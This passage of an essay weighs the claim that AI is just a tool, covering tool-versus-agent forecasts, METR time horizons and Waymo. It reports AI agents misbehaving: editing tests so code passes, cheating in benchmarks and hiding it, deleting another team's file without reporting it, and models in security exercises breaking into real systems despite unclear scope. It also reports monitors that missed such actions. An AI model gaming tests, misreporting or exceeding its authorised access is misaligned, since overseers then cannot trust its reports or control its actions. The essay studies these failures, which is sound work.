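Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become generally capable without becoming one all-purpose agent. He pictured many services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Some services might act on their own within a task, but none would need open-ended goals. Branwen summarizes Drexler's conclusion as a prediction that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

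Bostrom had objected to this kind of plan in *Superintelligence*. He argued that the economy contains so many tasks, and they change so quickly, that separate software for each would be hard to build, and that software able to learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Language models are evidence for his view, because companies now use the same model for coding, translation and research. Drexler's proposal to limit each assignment is still workable, since a general model can be given a bounded task with a fixed budget.

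The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied more directly to Branwen's technical argument. He accepted that people would build useful agents, and that these need not always have a human in the loop. But he argued that most of a system's intelligence would come from training a very large model to predict a fixed body of data. He compared this model to a forklift, with a light adapter on top that makes it a useful chatbot. On this view, agents would depend on tools for most of their ability. That may be right, but it offers little reassurance about safety, because anyone can run the large model inside Tallinn's loop.

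In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, accepts that competition pushes companies toward autonomous systems and proposes to change the incentives by law. He thinks the gravest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would make their developers strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. In some cases executives would face criminal liability. Developers could escape strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they have adequate guarantees of control.

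In the calculation about review, such a law would make the company count the $1 million mistake even when it harms strangers. The law would work less well for disasters that no company could pay for, so Aguirre also proposes regulation and limits on computing power. His starting limits are 10<sup>27</sup> calculations for training and running a model, and 10<sup>20</sup> per second while it runs. He thinks governments could enforce these limits because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips.

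Aguirre admits that better algorithms would weaken the limits. He cites a study of image recognition that found the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, developers would need only about 1 percent as much after five years. He also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. If so, a legal exemption for passive systems would have to take into account how people use a model as well as how its developer sells it.

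### From chat windows to agents

The first widely used chat models seemed to support Karnofsky. The 2023 Effective Altruism Forum thread *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* asked how the 2012 debate had turned out. One contributor thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than supporters of tools had expected but was, surprisingly, still "extremely non-agentic". A reply added that testers had to coax GPT-4 into doing things that even a rudimentary agent should have done unprompted.

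Another contributor expected AI systems to become agents by default. They would count themselves very wrong if, after five more years and no coordinated effort to slow down, leading systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to learn as they went. Developers built much of what this contributor expected before the five years were up. In 2024, Anthropic released a feature that let its model Claude operate a computer, and OpenAI followed in 2025 with Operator, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser.

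Scaffolds gave models a way to act, and reinforcement learning made them better at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. Software can check answers in both fields, so a model can practice at length without a person grading each attempt. This favors Branwen's view over Barak's, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

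METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the progress of agents by their "time horizon". It gives an agent tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each would take a human expert. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 12 hours, because agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people.

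*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly the figure rose. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The leading model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative.

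The exact figures are uncertain. The range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The trend is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. Plausible errors moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent.

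A 50 percent success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's risk report of May 2026 estimated that the best public models succeed 50 percent of the time on tasks about 12 hours long, but 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about an hour and a half. METR also finds that agents do worse on messy tasks than on the self-contained ones that make up most of its tests.

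In November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and more that call for judgment. One task asked models to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, and models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results give employers a good reason to keep people involved, but a person doesn't have to approve every action. An employer can let an agent do a long task alone and have an expert judge the finished product. This avoids much of the delay described by Amdahl's law, but an expert who looks only at the end can't stop a harmful action along the way.

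### Driverless cars

Karnofsky's example, Google Maps, still only shows a route, but Waymo, which has the same parent company, now runs cars that choose a route and drive it. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the software keeps changing, so data from older miles may be of little use for judging today's cars.

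Many reasonable people were therefore tempted to let software drive. Waymo's history also supports Karnofsky's expectation that people would test such systems first. The company drove on freeways for years before it offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. A year later, the state barred its driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city it serves and continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

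The ban is a small example of what Aguirre wants, a government taking autonomy away from a system until its maker can show it is safe. Regulators could do this easily because one company runs the cars and needs a permit. The cars still drive themselves on city streets, and remote staff step in when one runs into trouble.

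## Whether AI systems do what they are told

The objection's second claim, that AI does what people tell it to do, matters more the more freely software acts. People direct an AI system in three ways. Programmers write the code that runs it, engineers choose what training will reward, and users type requests. A system can comply with one kind of direction and go against another.

### Code, reward and request

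Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix `leap`, a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years count only if they are divisible by 400. The broken function ignores the exception. The project also has four tests:

```
leap(2024) should be True
leap(2023) should be False
leap(2000) should be True
leap(1900) should be False
```

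The function fails only the last test, because it counts 1900 as a leap year. The agent changes the `False` in that test to `True`, and every test passes. The function still counts 1900 as a leap year and will be wrong about 2100 too.

| What people specified | What it required | Did the agent comply? |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Run the model and save its edits | Yes |
| The reward in training | Make the tests pass | Yes |
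| The user's request | Make the function correct | No |

The computer executed its code exactly, but nothing in that code mentions leap years, so exact execution didn't guarantee a correct repair. The reward used in training explains the edit better. If engineers rewarded the model whenever tests passed, training favored anything that made them pass. Researchers call exploiting a reward in this way reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measures it with a set of programming problems in which agents can easily edit the tests or write the expected answers into the program.

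A small calculation shows why engineers find reward hacking hard to train away. Suppose a model can repair a program honestly in 40 percent of attempts and can pass by tampering in 95 percent, and each pass earns one point. Tampering then earns more on average. If the engineers catch a share *c* of the tampering and give it no points, honest work earns more only when:

```
0.95 × (1 − c) < 0.40,  so  c > 0.58
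```

They have to catch at least 58 percent of the tampering. If the program is so hard that honest repairs succeed only 10 percent of the time, they have to catch nearly 90 percent. This fits the finding in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) that models which don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI (Rogero, 2026), describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's model o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred. They then tested it on cases where human instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. The model strongly favored the grader, and more so as training went on.

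### AISafety.info's answer

The October 2024 version of AISafety.info's *Isn't AI just a tool like any other?* concedes that a program always does what its programmers wrote. But it replies that engineers produce frontier AI through deep learning, which makes the resulting model opaque and hard to predict. Good evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which searched for the source of one bad habit in its model Claude Mythos 5, with full access to the model and its training data, and found no definitive cause.

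People may also state a goal inadequately. Someone using an ordinary tool keeps adjusting it, whereas an AI that optimizes on its own may fulfill the literal instruction in a way nobody wanted. Rogero gives an early example, a boat in a video game that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. More recently, OpenAI used a scoring model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The scoring model happened to score replies about goblins higher, and several versions of ChatGPT mentioned them excessively.

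Even a passive tool can fail this way. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a program that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The program looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

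AISafety.info's emphasis on literal instructions fits older systems better than language models. Rogero reports that models sometimes cheat even when their written reasoning refers to an instruction not to cheat, so misreading the request can't explain those cases.

AISafety.info then argues that an AI may discover instrumental goals, such as gaining power, deceiving people and preventing them from switching it off. The evidence for this is partial. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. Rogero summarizes experiments in which Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. These results show AI systems using harmful means to reach particular ends, but the claim that future systems will seek power because it helps with almost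 any goal is still a forecast.

AISafety.info, like Branwen, expects even systems designed as tools to become more like agents. This was also a forecast, though some companies were already openly trying to build agents. The spread of agents since then supports the forecast.

### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI with him, reply more briefly in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that AIs are "grown, not crafted", meaning engineers run a training process and get whatever behavior it produces.

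Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reported in the model's documentation that it sometimes returned values that would pass a test instead of solving the problem, or altered the test. Some users also said that it hid these shortcuts in other files. Neither Anthropic nor the users had asked for this. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the available training methods reward models for any cheating that goes unnoticed.

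The documentation is strong evidence that a model can do things that neither its makers nor its users want. The claim about hiding is weaker because it rests on users' reports. The explanation also leaves out that engineers can reward honest failure and look harder for cheating. Some models cheat far more than others, even though companies grow all of them.

### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, compares how often 20 models cheat as agents on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant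 five times.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, so small differences near the top mean little, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

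In one scenario, somebody asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Yudkowsky imagined a similar case in 2012, in which a tool frees up storage by overwriting everyone's music.

Even at the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 percent, an agent would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks (1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>), if that rate carried over to everyday work and each task were independent.

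Telling a model not to cheat helps, but not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0 percent when the instructions didn't forbid cheating, and 8.5 percent when they listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the added instructions made four models cheat more often. In an earlier METR test that Rogero reproduces, the rate was 80 percent both with and without the sentence "Please do not cheat."

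Models don't reliably report what they have done, either. The UK's AI Security Institute asked models about their conduct after cybersecurity tests in which each had tried to cheat at least once. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the models often didn't admit cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Agents also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 34 percent when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, 33 percent cheated when their instructions said that work would count if it passed the visible tests. Some of this last group arguably did what they were told, because that instruction made the tests part of the request.

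Results from real use are less precise. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening checks on their work, and that it rated nearly 2 percent of the coding sessions it studied as severe. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from public posts, of which 1,566 concern overeagerness and only 45 concern tampering with tests. Nobody has verified these complaints, and the collection can't show how often these problems occur, because people rarely post about an agent that did as they asked.

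### Break-ins during security exercises

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. In each, Anthropic was testing a model's hacking ability by having it retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were in scope. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

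People had therefore told the models to attack something and given them false information about where they were. In July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgment in September, saying it had relied too much on the models' statements that the internet was simulated. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

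The models responded differently to similar mistakes:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, since its name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often.
- An unreleased research model first concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but in most reruns it continued.
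- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed its behavior in reruns, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize the same evidence as real when they saw it without the rest of the exercise. This supports Anthropic's view that the task biased the model's reasoning.

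Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to conceal evidence or had goals beyond the exercises. It scanned about 481 million records of the models' work and found no other incident as severe. Anthropic was investigating its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together before attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Rogero writes that the agents were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

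### Whether every failure is a human error

Defenders of the tool view can reply that people caused all of this. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says the OpenAI case is more about containment than about an attacker, and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

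The misconfiguration was a necessary cause, but not the only one. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in simulation, keeping the human mistake and changing the model. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real network could be lower.

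Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorized actions online.

A broader version of the reply also counts choosing a bad reward as human error. That is fair as a point about responsibility, since a company should answer for what its product does. But "AI does what we tell it" then means only that people caused the AI's behavior, which is equally true of a bridge that collapses. Knowing this isn't enough for a user to predict whether an agent will repair a program or alter the tests.

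Defenders of this reply also concede that people need safeguards, because they will keep misconfiguring networks and choosing bad rewards, just as chainsaws need chain brakes because even careful users slip. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But another of its monitors would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

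### Training models to obey

Gray Swan's lowest scores suggest that developers can train models to respect what people ask. Anthropic's simulated coding tasks also suggest this. Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that removing training tasks that rewarded cheating helped. It also uses deliberately impossible tasks, in which the model earns reward only by accepting failure.

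Training can also make a model more likely to misbehave. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, eight ordinary Claude models never carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how far good behavior learned in training carries over to other situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised scores on it, but separate audits showed no such gain. A low cheating rate is therefore more reassuring when the test differs from what the developer trained on. Gray Swan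 keeps its scenarios private for this reason, though a developer could still train on similar ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and their argument doesn't depend on models being perfectly obedient. They think control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they expect safety concerns and regulation to slow adoption, as with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Slower adoption would give people time to find failures like the one in Epic's sepsis program.

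They also expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI are evidence against this, because they happened while the companies were testing models, and slow adoption by customers would not have prevented them. But isolating a test network takes ordinary engineering, so the incidents are weaker evidence against the claim that people can stay in control.
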